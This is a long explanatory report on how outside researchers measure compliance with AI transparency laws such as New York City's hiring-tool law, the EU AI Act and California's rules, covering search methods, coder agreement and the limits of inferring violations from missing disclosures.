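# Measuring compliance with AI obligations from outside: methods, costs and findings

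## What counts as complying with an AI rule, and what can an outsider see?

AI transparency rules are laws, or sometimes public promises by companies, that require those who build or use AI systems to publish documents, tell people when a machine is involved, answer requests or mark what a system generates. New York City has enforced one for hiring software since 2023. The European Union's AI Act, which applies in all member states, has introduced several since 2025, and three California laws began to apply at the start of 2026. Each duty under these rules is an obligation, and a disclosure is any document, notice or label that an obligation requires someone to show to the public or to an affected person.

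Measuring compliance from outside means checking these obligations using access anyone can get, such as a browser, an email address, a job application or a paid account. Researchers working this way cannot compel answers or inspect a company's servers, so much of the subject is working out what they can still establish.

### Why outsiders measure at all

Regulators can compel answers, but one reason outsiders also check compliance is that an agency with a small staff cannot read every company's website and tends to wait for complaints. Enforcement of New York's hiring law is complaint-driven, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. But an applicant who never receives a notice has no reason to suspect that software screened the application, and so no reason to complain.

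In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city agency in charge, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the agency's own reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the agency had found one. The agency had particular trouble with employers that disclosed nothing, according to a summary of the audit on the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

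In the EU the difficulty is more that little reaches the public. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, can request information, demand access to a model and impose fines. But its "first tool of choice" for the most advanced models is a technical dialogue with the provider, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, the AI Office must publish its formal decisions about the AI systems it supervises and name the parties, but this duty does not cover informal dialogues. National authorities are the main enforcers of the Act's labelling rules, and member states were late in setting up their governance of the Act, according to the same regulation.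 Outside findings can also feed into official work, since the AI Office may act on a complaint as well as on its own initiative.

### Five kinds of obligation

Duties to publish are the simplest to check. Outsiders can collect documents from the web and then carry out a completeness review, in which readers score each text against a list of items it should contain. For example, California's AB 2013 requires developers to post documentation on their websites about the data behind their generative AI systems, as Tech Policy Press' *California Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises. Some rules also specify where a document must appear, which makes it easier to establish that it is missing. According to European Commission guidance, the public summary of training content that EU law requires must appear on the provider's official website and alongside the model wherever the provider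 distributes it.

A duty to notify may leave no public trace, because only the applicant or customer receives the notice. A researcher has to become that person or recruit one. In a mystery-shopper study, the tester acts as an ordinary user and records what happens. California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which are systems that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that an operator that knows a user is a minor must send a reminder to take a break every three hours during a sustained conversation. Testing this requires a session of more than three hours and an account that the operator knows belongs to a minor, since a missing reminder is otherwise not a violation.

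Other duties apply only when someone makes a request. Researchers can test these with a correspondence study, in which they send requests to many organisations and code the replies, delays and silences, but not everyone has the right to ask. For example, Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to make documentation available to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. A start-up with such a plan can test compliance by requesting the documents, but an academic without one has no right to them, so a refusal would not show that the provider had broken the rule.

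Where an obligation concerns a system's behaviour, researchers can test the system by hand or through API probing, which means sending planned queries through a programming interface and analysing the outputs. Article 50 requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, so a tester can generate a few hundred images and run a detector on them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission's guidelines tell providers to make a means of detection available, and a voluntary code of practice commits signatories to offer one free, with limited exceptions. For plain text, signatories may restrict access to verified experts, including researchers. Testers also need to know the exemptions. The code doesn't require a watermark on text shorter than 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a study of one-line chatbot answers would find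 no marks, but that wouldn't show that a signatory had broken the code.

Outsiders can't see most internal records. The technical documentation that Article 53 requires stays with the provider until the AI Office or a national authority requests it. SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days, but the public will get only anonymised annual summaries, the first due by January 2027 (National Law Review, *California’s SB 53*, 2026). Outsiders therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as a whistleblower's account or a regulator's decision. Occasionally an internal duty has effects that outsiders can observe. For example, GPAI providers need a copyright policy that respects publishers' reservations of rights, and a publisher that has reserved its rights can check its own server logs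 for the developer's crawler.

A single article can impose several kinds of obligation. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53* requires records for authorities, documents for downstream companies, an internal policy and a public summary. A researcher who finds the summary has checked only one of these four requirements.

### The rules and their dates

The AI Act divides its duties between providers, who develop a system or model and put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use a system professionally. The California and New York laws have their own categories.

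| Rule | Who must comply | What people outside should be able to see | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies that use an automated employment decision tool | Summary of a bias audit; notices to candidates and employees | Enforcement since 5 July 2023 |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of GPAI models on the EU market | Public summary of training content | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
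| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and deployers of certain AI systems | Notice that a user is dealing with AI; machine-readable marks on output; labels on deepfakes and some public-interest text; notice of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | 2 August 2026; for marks, systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | Training-data documentation on the developer's website | 1 January 2026 |
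| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Transparency report for each new or substantially modified model; from large developers also a safety framework | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots available in California | Notice that the chatbot is AI where users could be misled; reminders for known minors; published self-harm protocol | 1 January 2026 |

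The New York date comes from *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, by the enforcing agency, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The original EU timetable, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces, applied the chapter on GPAI models from 2 August 2025 but delayed the article on fines for their providers until the general start date a year later. The July 2026 amendment changed neither date and added the December deadline for marking. AB 2013's date also appears in the official digest to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). SB 243's date follows from California's usual rule that most bills signed in one year take effect on 1 January of the next unless they set another date, as GovBuddy's *SB 53* explains.

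A tester who found unmarked images in October 2026 could not call that a breach without knowing when the system had gone on the market. If it was on the market before August, the provider had until December to comply.

### Four claims about one document

A researcher who finds a training-content summary on a GPAI provider's website knows that the document exists, and can check whether it is complete by comparing it with the Commission's mandatory template field by field. Checking whether the summary is true, meaning that the developer used the listed sources and no other important ones, requires evidence from outside the document. Whether the provider has obeyed the law also depends on facts that the summary may not contain. For example, the summary must be public by the day the model goes on the market, and further training on new data can require an update.

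A summary for an older model can be lawful but incomplete. A provider whose model was on the market before August 2025 may leave gaps where it cannot retrieve the information despite its best efforts, provided that it states and justifies them. That provider does not have to publish a summary until August 2027. For a new model, even a full and accurate summary breaks the rule if it appears three months after launch.

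Declarations of compliance deserve even more caution, because until someone checks a declaration, it is evidence only that somebody wrote it. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, for explicit references to the AI Act. The search covered more than four million repository cards (the description pages of models, datasets and applications), as well as discussions and change logs, and found a little over 1,500 relevant records. The compliance statements mostly concerned who was responsible for complying and seldom how anyone did so. Some cards declared that the Act did not apply because the model was not a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model. In discussions, users reported alleged violations, which the researchers counted but did not verify.

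### Rates and errors

A study of this kind produces an observed rate, which is the share of checked organisations or systems for which researchers found what the rule requires. In a typical case, described in Consumer Reports' *New Research*, students looked for bias audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers, spending at most 30 minutes on each. Of these, 267 had open jobs within New York City's jurisdiction, and among those the students found 14 audit reports and 12 notices. The observed rate for audits is therefore 5%, but it would have been under 4% if the researchers had divided by all 391 employers.

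The compliance rate is the share of organisations under the duty that fulfil it, and neither number measures that. Calculating it requires knowing the scope, which is the set of organisations, models or systems the obligation applies to. Local Law 144 covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers largely judge for themselves whether theirs qualify. The rate could have been anywhere from about 5%, if all 267 employers used such a tool, to 100%, if only the 14 with audits did. *Null Compliance* (2024) uses its title as the term for this situation, in which a missing disclosure shows neither compliance nor violation.

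Searching also introduces errors. A false negative is a disclosure that exists but that the researchers miss, which can put a law-abiding company on a list of offenders. A 30-minute search limit makes some of these likely. The New York team wrote to employers afterwards and asked them to correct mistakes. A false positive is an irrelevant match counted as a hit, which in compliance work lets an offender off. In the Hugging Face study, the search term "AIA" produced 1,400 false positives, mainly because "aia" is the code for the Arosi language and because garbled characters also matched. The two coders discarded 1,764 of 3,332 matches as irrelevant or not in English, so a count without manual reading would have been more than double the number they kept.

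Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is supposed to stand for, and even an error-free count can lack it. On Hugging Face, 99.5% of hosted applications have a repository card, compared with 66.4% of models. An application cannot run without a card, because the card holds its configuration settings, and Mojica-Hanke and her co-authors checked only whether the file existed. The 99.5% is therefore almost useless as a measure of documentation, and the gap does not show that application developers are more forthcoming than model developers.

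### Agreement between coders

Much of this work depends on people judging whether a text contains what it should. Studies usually have two coders label the same items independently and then report inter-rater agreement, often as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders visit the same 100 employer websites and each records a notice on 10 of them. They agree on 5 sites with a notice and 85 without, so their raw agreement is 90%. But two coders who each picked 10 sites at random would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of the sites on average. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each coder had recorded notices on half of the sites, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% raw agreement would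 have given a kappa of 0.8. When disclosures are rare, as they were in New York, raw agreement makes the coding look more reliable than it is.

The Hugging Face labels show this effect in real data. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues report 96% agreement overall and a very high kappa of 0.93. The coders agreed more often on change logs than on cards (98% against 95%), yet kappa was slightly lower for change logs (0.89 against 0.91). The kappa formula implies that chance would have produced roughly 82% agreement on the change logs and a little under half on the cards. Kappa does not measure whether the coders are right, since two coders who both miss a notice because neither opened the page it was on still count as agreeing.

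## How do researchers find and collect the disclosures a law requires?

Researchers follow much the same procedure whichever law they are checking. They list the organisations, decide where a disclosure should appear, search for it, save what they find and discard irrelevant matches. Two people then code the rest, and ideally the team repeats the process some months later. Many of the errors in a compliance study arise during collection, before coding begins, because the coders can only label what the search found.

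### From a list of organisations to a set of coded documents

Few laws come with a list of the organisations they bind, so researchers build one from available sources such as a stock index, a business directory or a platform's catalogue. If the list leaves out small firms, researchers miss those firms' disclosures and violations. It can also include organisations with no duty to disclose anything, as the list of 391 New York employers may have done.

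If a rule doesn't say where a disclosure must appear, a company might put it in the help centre, the legal section or a PDF linked from a single product page. A researcher who checks only the legal section will wrongly record the disclosure as missing if it is somewhere else.

Researchers can search for disclosures by hand or with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves pages, and the two methods have different weaknesses. A person can start a job application to see what appears on the next page, and can recognise a bias audit titled "Our approach to fair hiring", but can't read thousands of websites. A crawler can cover that many but usually misses anything behind a form or a login. If it looks for fixed English phrases, it also misses documents with odd titles and a French developer's summary written in French. Searching for a phrase like "bias audit" also returns false positives,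 such as blog posts about bias audits.

Researchers need dated copies of every page they check, including pages where they find nothing. Otherwise a company can publish the missing document the next day and say it was there all along.

Researchers then use a filter, usually a keyword search, to narrow the collection until it is small enough to read. The filter's precision is the share of its matches that are relevant, which researchers can measure by reading the matches. Its recall is the share of all relevant documents that it caught. Recall is much harder to estimate because it depends on documents that nobody has read. Researchers can read a random sample of the rejected documents, but if relevant ones are rare, even a large sample may contain none.

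The people who code the disclosures need written rules, and if they add a category, they have to recheck the disclosures they have already coded. Researchers who repeat a search need to use the same list and rules as the original, or a change in method will look like a change in behaviour.

### Searching Hugging Face for the AI Act

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues followed most of these steps in their November 2026 study of Hugging Face. They set out to collect every public repository instead of a sample, covering those created between the platform's launch in January 2016 and 2 September 2026, one month after the Act's labelling duties and its fines for GPAI providers began to apply. For each model, dataset and hosted application, they gathered the card, the discussion threads, and the titles and messages in the change log. The download took about three weeks, so some cards include edits made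 as late as 27 September.

Even this search missed some repositories. The study does not cover gated repositories, where visitors must accept terms before they can see the contents. These may matter out of proportion to their number, because an owner might restrict access specifically to comply with the Act. Other repositories disappeared or became private after the researchers collected the names but before they fetched the contents.

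The researchers searched the text for four patterns: "AI Act", "AIA", "artificial intelligence act" and the regulation's number, 2024/1689. By default, their database program ignores words of fewer than four letters, which would have excluded "AI" and "Act", so they lowered the limit to two. The search also ignored capitals, accents and punctuation. This caught variants such as "AI-Act", but it also meant that garbled text could match "AIA".

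The table gives the results by source, with precision worked out from the study's counts.

| Source | Records searched | Matches | Relevant | Precision | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository cards | About 4.2 million | 2,000 | 1,394 | 70% | 0.91 |
| Discussions | About 1 million | 73 | 41 | 56% | 0.79 |
| Change-log entries | More than 70 million | 1,259 | 132 | 10% | 0.89 |
| All | More than 75 million | 3,332 | 1,567 | 47% | 0.93 |

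The string "AIA", which produced the 1,400 false positives, explains most of the difference between the cards and the change logs. Of its 1,405 matches, 1,011 were in the change logs of datasets, probably because many datasets sort their files by language code. Including the abbreviation was a sensible precaution against missing relevant records, but without it the search would have returned roughly 1,930 records, about 81% of them relevant, and would have lost at most a handful of relevant ones.

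The precision figures also depend on a narrow definition of relevance, which excluded passing mentions of the Act and anything not in English. A card in German with a detailed compliance statement would have counted as irrelevant, even though the search had correctly found it.

Both coders independently assigned one of six labels to each of the 3,332 records. Four labels covered statements about compliance or responsibility, tools for checking compliance, material explaining the Act, and reports of alleged violations. A fifth marked false positives. The coders added the sixth, for claims that the Act does not apply, partway through the work, and both then relabelled the records they had already done. They calculated kappa, a measure of agreement between coders, before settling their remaining disagreements through discussion.

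The overall kappa is higher than the kappa for any single source. This can happen because pooling the sources makes the labels more varied, which lowers chance agreement. The relevant figure for claims about the discussions is 0.79. The coders initially disagreed on 11 of those 73 threads.

The 1,394 relevant cards made up 0.03% of all cards. Of the relevant cards, 81% contained statements about compliance or responsibility, typically a sentence or a paragraph long. The share was 94% among models. Among hosted applications, the largest group of relevant cards described tools for checking compliance with the Act. The discussions included 15 reports of alleged violations, but one user opened ten of them. Other users reported that person as a spammer in three cases, and repository owners hid two of the threads.

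The 0.03% figure doesn't measure compliance with the Act or with any one obligation in it, because a provider can publish a training-content summary and a copyright policy without naming the Act on the model card, and this search would miss both. The duty to publish these documents also doesn't apply to many repositories. A small model that only identifies bird calls, for example, is not a general-purpose model. Some owners may respond to the law by withdrawing a model. The owners of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 wrote in a discussion that they had deprecated both models, partly to get ahead of the Act's requirements.

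A claim of compliance doesn't establish much either. One model card stated that its licence aimed to support responsible use "while ensuring compliance" with copyright, data protection and the AI Act, but a licence can't show what the developer trained the model on. Another owner argued that a model fell outside the general-purpose category because its training had used fewer than 10^23 operations. That threshold comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, not the Act itself. A model outside the category can still fall under other parts of the Act, including the labelling rules.

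Mojica-Hanke and her co-authors say they measured references to the Act, not compliance with it. To get closer to measuring compliance, researchers would have to search for the required documents, for instance by looking for the headings in the Commission's template, although public summaries can also be hard to find.

### Finding what a government register leaves out

A register, or inventory, of government AI is a list in which public bodies describe the AI systems they use. Researchers can find these disclosures easily because the register already collects them, but it is hard to find out what is missing because the public bodies usually fill in the register themselves. Duties to publish this information are still uncommon. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found them in only 18% of countries, while 58% had some kind of framework for AI transparency.

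New York City has published such a list every year since Local Law 35, which is separate from the hiring law, first required it. The list covers tools that use AI or similar data analysis, help make policy decisions and materially affect the public. For 2025, 58 agencies took part, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). Nineteen reported a total of 86 tools, up from 31 in 2022 and 55 in 2024, and the other 39 agencies reported none.

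The city presents this record number as a sign of its commitment to transparency, but agencies may just be using more AI. Each entry gives the date the agency first used the tool, so a researcher could partly separate the two explanations. If a tool in use since 2021 first appears in the latest list, either the earlier lists were incomplete, or the tool or the reporting rules have changed.

The New York State Comptroller has reviewed New York City's AI governance twice. The original audit covered January 2019 to November 2022 and sampled agencies including the police, the education department and the Department of Buildings. A follow-up report on 27 August 2026 found that the city had only partially implemented each of the three recommendations made in 2023 and that agencies were not clearly reporting their AI tools, according to Smart Cities Dive. City & State's *State audit finds room for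 improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still has no complete inventory of these tools and relies on agencies to report their own.

During the first audit, Department of Buildings officials said that they had no AI policies because they did not use AI, the local newspaper The Forum reported. But the department allowed facade inspectors to use AI to find defects, and did not require them to say whether they had. The department also reported no AI tools for 2025. This may be correct if the inspectors' software does not count as a tool of the department, or if they have stopped using it, but an outsider cannot tell from the list.

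In November 2026, the city's latest list was still the one for 2025, according to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026). The city must also set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess agencies' tools and handle complaints from the public. City & State reported in August that the office had been due by June and that the budget included six positions, but that the city had announced nothing more about the office's work.

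Outsiders without an auditor's access can compare a register with other public records. In New York State's separate inventory, only 13 of roughly 100 agencies had reported any AI, for a total of 19 programs. For *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (2026), Jie Jenny Zou looked for systems that appeared in contracts or publicity but not in that inventory. The Department of Motor Vehicles, for example, had listed two AI tools but not the facial recognition system it has used against fraud since 2010. Contract records showed that the State Police used Dataminr, an AI system for monitoring threats, yet the force did not appear in the inventory.

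These omissions may not be violations, because state agencies can ask to keep a tool off the public list for safety or privacy reasons. The state did not disclose how many had done so. The method only finds systems that leave a trace outside the register, so researchers can use it to prove that a register is incomplete but not to measure how much is missing. The state plans to publish its next inventory on 30 December 2026.

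The UK's register operates under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which became mandatory for central government departments and some other public bodies in February 2024. The standard is government policy and has no statutory basis. For *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, Pi, Li and Singh (2026) read the official guidance and analysed the published records, finding fewer than ten tools registered in 2022 and roughly eighty by 2025. Nobody checks the records from outside, and departments face no penalty for failing to register a tool.

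A few British entries go beyond what the standard requires. For example, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology registered a chatbot that answers staff questions about human resources, although purely internal tools are generally out of scope. To calculate a compliance rate, researchers would therefore have to remove the voluntary entries from the eighty, as well as reliably estimate how many tools are in scope.

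Registers record what public bodies formally acknowledge, which may differ from what their staff do. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) describes such acknowledgements as stated adoption, as opposed to revealed behaviour. An inventory can show that an agency has a licence for a language model but reveals much less about whether officials routinely write documents with it.

### Following the same system from year to year

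The US federal AI inventory is now large and old enough for researchers to study how its entries change. Earlier checks treated each release separately. One found that roughly half of agencies or more had not published their required inventories. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it reviewed. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, instead tried to trace individual systems through the 2023, 2024 and 2025 releases, which contained 710, 2,133 and 3,611 entries.

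Matching the entries was difficult because the 2024 file had no identifiers and agencies often renamed their systems. The researchers began with exact matches of identifiers or titles and a few simple variations. They then scored every possible pair of the remaining entries on the similarity of titles, descriptions and offices, and an algorithm proposed the best overall set of pairs. One researcher reviewed the proposals with high scores. The reviewer accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" as the same system, with a score of 0.51, but rejected a match between a climate change tool and an asset assessment tool that scored 0.48. With scores this close, relying only on an automatic cut-off would have been risky.

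The team matched 1,332 entries on the 2024 list, or about 62% of it, to entries on the 2025 list. Agencies might have renamed, merged or split the rest, so the team did not assume that those had been retired.

Das and colleagues also recorded whether the rules required each answer, so that they wouldn't count every empty cell as a failure. They sorted the answers into six categories: a substantive answer, an explicit no, not applicable, blank, unknown and withheld. They then compared answers only where the rules required one in both years, which left much less data. Of the 1,332 linked entries, 548 required an answer in both years about how the agency had obtained or developed the system, but only 26 required one in both years about an impact assessment.

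For 485 linked entries, agencies had to report in both years whether the system used personally identifiable information. Of these entries, 102 gained an answer and 90 lost one, and most of the change came from two departments. The Department of Justice accounted for 100 of the gains, and the Department of Veterans Affairs for 76 of the losses. The totals alone show a small improvement, not that a large department stopped answering for 76 entries.

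An agency can also avoid questions about a system by reclassifying it. Of the 272 linked uses that agencies had classified in 2024 as affecting rights or safety, 44 fell outside the "high-impact" category that replaced those labels in 2025, so agencies no longer had to answer questions about impact assessments, monitoring and appeals for them. Agencies classified 28 of the 44 directly as "not high-impact", for which the rules required no explanation, and gave none for 18 of them. Where the rules did require a justification, the Department of Justice used the same sentence in all 32 of its entries.

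Changes in the questionnaire can create apparent trends in AI use. In 2024, agencies reported common commercial AI tools one use at a time, and in 2025 each agency answered once for all its uses. The share of agencies reporting AI for summarising long documents rose from 39% to 87%. Some of that increase is probably real, but some likely reflects the easier form.

Researchers need to keep old releases so they can detect changes. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security reported that people could use an established process to contest outcomes involving Hurricane Score, a tool that scores individuals for case management. In 2025, it reported that the law precluded an appeal, and it did not explain the change. A reader with only the 2025 file would not know that the answer had changed.

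British records can be out of date, as Pi and colleagues found with a police tool for assessing the risk of domestic abuse. Its record, published in 2022, included a promise of an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 nobody had updated the record, and only other sources showed that the police had put the project on hold.

Das and colleagues used the federal files as they stood in April 2026, and agencies have since revised their reports. Homeland Security retired Hurricane Score and three other AI uses in July. Veterans Affairs completed its risk-management answers for most of its uses and moved the others to categories that no longer require them. Researchers who want current information have to check the agencies' own updates as well as the consolidated inventory.

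## What does it prove when an employer has posted no notice or audit?

Researchers who look for the disclosures required by New York City's Local Law 144 usually find none. The student search of 391 employers' websites found 18 bias audits and 13 notices, including those from employers with no open jobs in the city. How much the missing disclosures prove depends on how many of the other employers used a tool the law covers.

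### Who has to post what

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an automated employment decision tool to screen candidates for jobs or employees for promotion. They may use a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year and they have published a summary of the results in the employment section of their website. They also have to tell candidates that they use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. They can do this with the job advert, or by email or post. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, but the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one advert.

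The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for the same job. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

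Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5, keep using the tool and still comply. But federal discrimination law still applies, and a published audit could help a regulator or a rejected applicant build a case. An employer with a bad result therefore has a reason to keep it private, especially if it thinks a federal lawsuit would cost more than the city's fines.

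According to DLA Piper, a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human decisions under the city's rules, and so falls under the law, in three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion, including one reached by a person.

Suppose two employers buy the same program for scoring résumés. One counts the score for 40% of its decision, and an interview and a work sample for 30% each. The other counts the score for 30% and the interview for 40%. Only the first employer needs an audit, although both employers' application forms may look the same. The law also gives outsiders no formal way to challenge an employer's conclusion that it is exempt.

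### How the students searched

*Null Compliance*, the study by Wright and colleagues that introduced the term, started from 568 employers that had hired graduates of Cornell University's classes of 2021 and 2022. The researchers also included the country's 100 top-ranked internship providers and employers whose audits they had found in a pilot search soon after the law took effect. They then removed businesses far from New York, which left 511 employers, and randomly sampled 391 of these.

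Including employers already known to have posted audits probably raised the observed rate. The pilot had found audits from 14 employers. If all 14 were still in the pool, a random draw of 391 out of 511 would include about 11 of them, more than half of the 18 audits in the final count. Without those 11, the observed rate would be about 2% instead of 5%. This calculation is rough, since some of the 14 may hire Cornell graduates and so have been in the pool anyway. The sample also leans towards professional jobs, so the result may not hold for warehouses or restaurant chains.

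The 155 investigators were students in a large lecture class who took part for extra credit. After an hour of training, they spent at most 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, as a job seeker might. In the first round, two students checked each employer. In the second round, each student checked three more employers, with less overlap between students. The searches ran from 24 October to 9 November 2023, about four months after enforcement began.

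To avoid missing anything, the students saved whatever might be relevant, and the researchers checked it afterwards. Only 31% of the documents the students flagged as possible audits were audits. Large employers' websites carried privacy notices, diversity reports and pay audits, which even trained students found hard to tell apart from the notices and audits they were looking for. Several supposed notices turned out to be statements that the company did not use automated tools, or did not rely on them alone. Not relying on a tool alone doesn't exempt an employer, because the tool can still carry more weight than any other factor.

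Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice that met the researchers' reading of the law. But to avoid harming their own job prospects, the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The count of 13 notices is therefore a weaker measure of compliance than the count of 18 audits, which employers must post on their websites.

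### Seven explanations for a missing disclosure

Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons why a search might find nothing. The table adds what each would mean legally.

| What may be happening at the employer | Has it broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated tool | No |
| It uses a covered tool but doesn't know about the law | Yes |
| It has decided that its tool falls outside the definition | Only if it is wrong |
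| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but has decided not to publish it | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It has posted the document where it is hard to find | Possibly, since the audit summary must be clear and conspicuous |

Outsiders can't tell these situations apart, so the researchers use "null compliance" to describe what the public knows about an employer. The employer is still either complying or not, and it may know which.

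There is some evidence that employers withhold audits. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law, and concluded that it had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors told the interviewers about clients who had paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to post it. Wright's team also knew of one employer that had taken its audit down before the students began searching. An archived copy showed impact ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. The employer did not reply to the team's questions and may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

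### How high or low compliance could be

Even without knowing the scope, it is possible to work out what each assumption about it would imply. If a share *s* of the 391 employers is in scope, and all 18 that posted an audit are among them, then:

compliance rate = 18 / (391 × *s*)

| Share in scope (*s*) | Employers in scope | Compliance rate | In scope with no audit found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 391 | 4.6% | 373 |
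| 0.50 | 196 | 9% | 178 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 18% | 80 |
| 0.10 | 39 | 46% | 21 |
| 0.046 | 18 | 100% | 0 |

These figures concern only the duty to post an audit. They also assume that the students missed nothing, and the study provides evidence against that. When the team emailed the employers through the non-profit Consumer Reports, 26 completed a survey, and their replies revealed two audits that the team had not seen. If those 26 were typical, the search missed about 30 audits across the whole sample, more than it found, and the compliance rate at *s* = 0.25 would be 49% instead of 18%. They were probably not typical, because an employer with an audit to show has more reason to answer. Still, missed documents could change the estimate as much as uncertainty about the scope does.

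The numerator could also be too high. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not cover its tool. If the employer was right, it should not count as complying, because it had no duty to post the audit. Employers might post audits voluntarily out of caution or to improve their reputation.

Null compliance gives a convincing reason not to accuse any particular employer, but a weaker reason to draw no conclusion about employers as a group. If the search missed nothing, full compliance would require that no more than 18 of these 391 employers used a covered tool. That seems unlikely for a group that includes many large companies and leading internship providers, and the auditors' accounts of unposted audits are further evidence against it. It is therefore reasonable to believe that some employers in the sample were breaking the law, but the study can't show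 which ones or how many.

### What evidence would narrow the range

An upper limit on *s* is easier to establish than a lower one. Some vendors name their clients, and the code of an online application form can reveal whose software runs it. If researchers found traces of hiring software at 200 of the 391 employers and could rule out tools built in-house at the others, *s* would be at most 0.51 and the compliance rate at least 9%. But the traces wouldn't show whether an employer had switched on the scoring feature or how much weight recruiters gave the score.

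The same problem affects broader figures on software use. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500 and cite an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software. This software often includes automated ranking, but an employer can use it just to store applications and schedule interviews. The gap between 2% and 98% is a good reason to investigate, but not an estimate of how many companies are breaking the law.

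Researchers can ask employers directly whether the law applies to them. Of the 26 that answered Wright's team, 23 said it did not. Taking the other three as in scope gives *s* = 0.12 and a compliance rate of about 40%. However, this measures how many employers say they are covered, and they may be wrong. Only about 7% of the employers the team emailed completed the survey. A confidential survey of how recruiters use scores, with no mention of the law, would probably give a better estimate.

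Employers can also respond to the law by avoiding the tools it covers. One company replied that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. A researcher who found that company on a vendor's client list would have wrongly counted it as covered by the law.

Subpoenas could show whether individual employers used a covered tool, and a small random sample would help a regulator estimate compliance across the whole group. Suppose it demanded records from a random 50 of the 391 employers and found that 10 used a covered tool. The best estimate of *s* would be 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.11 to 0.33. The compliance rate would then lie between about 14% and 41%, still a wide range but much narrower than 5% to 100%.

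Gerchick and colleagues identified only 11 audit firms behind all the reports they collected. A regulator could also ask each firm how many audits it had delivered for tools in use in the city, and compare the total with the number posted. The difference would be the minimum number of audits that employers had withheld.

### What the state's auditors found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is better placed than any researcher to gather this evidence. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave it no power to investigate proactively. But Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the State Comptroller's auditors found the law allowed proactive enforcement and the department rarely did it. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which carries out bias audits under the law and so has a commercial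 interest in stricter enforcement.

The Comptroller's audit of December 2025 covered July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and complaint records, and repeated its review of 32 companies. They found at least 17 potential violations, while the department had found one. The auditors' findings concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of those who carried them out, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results.

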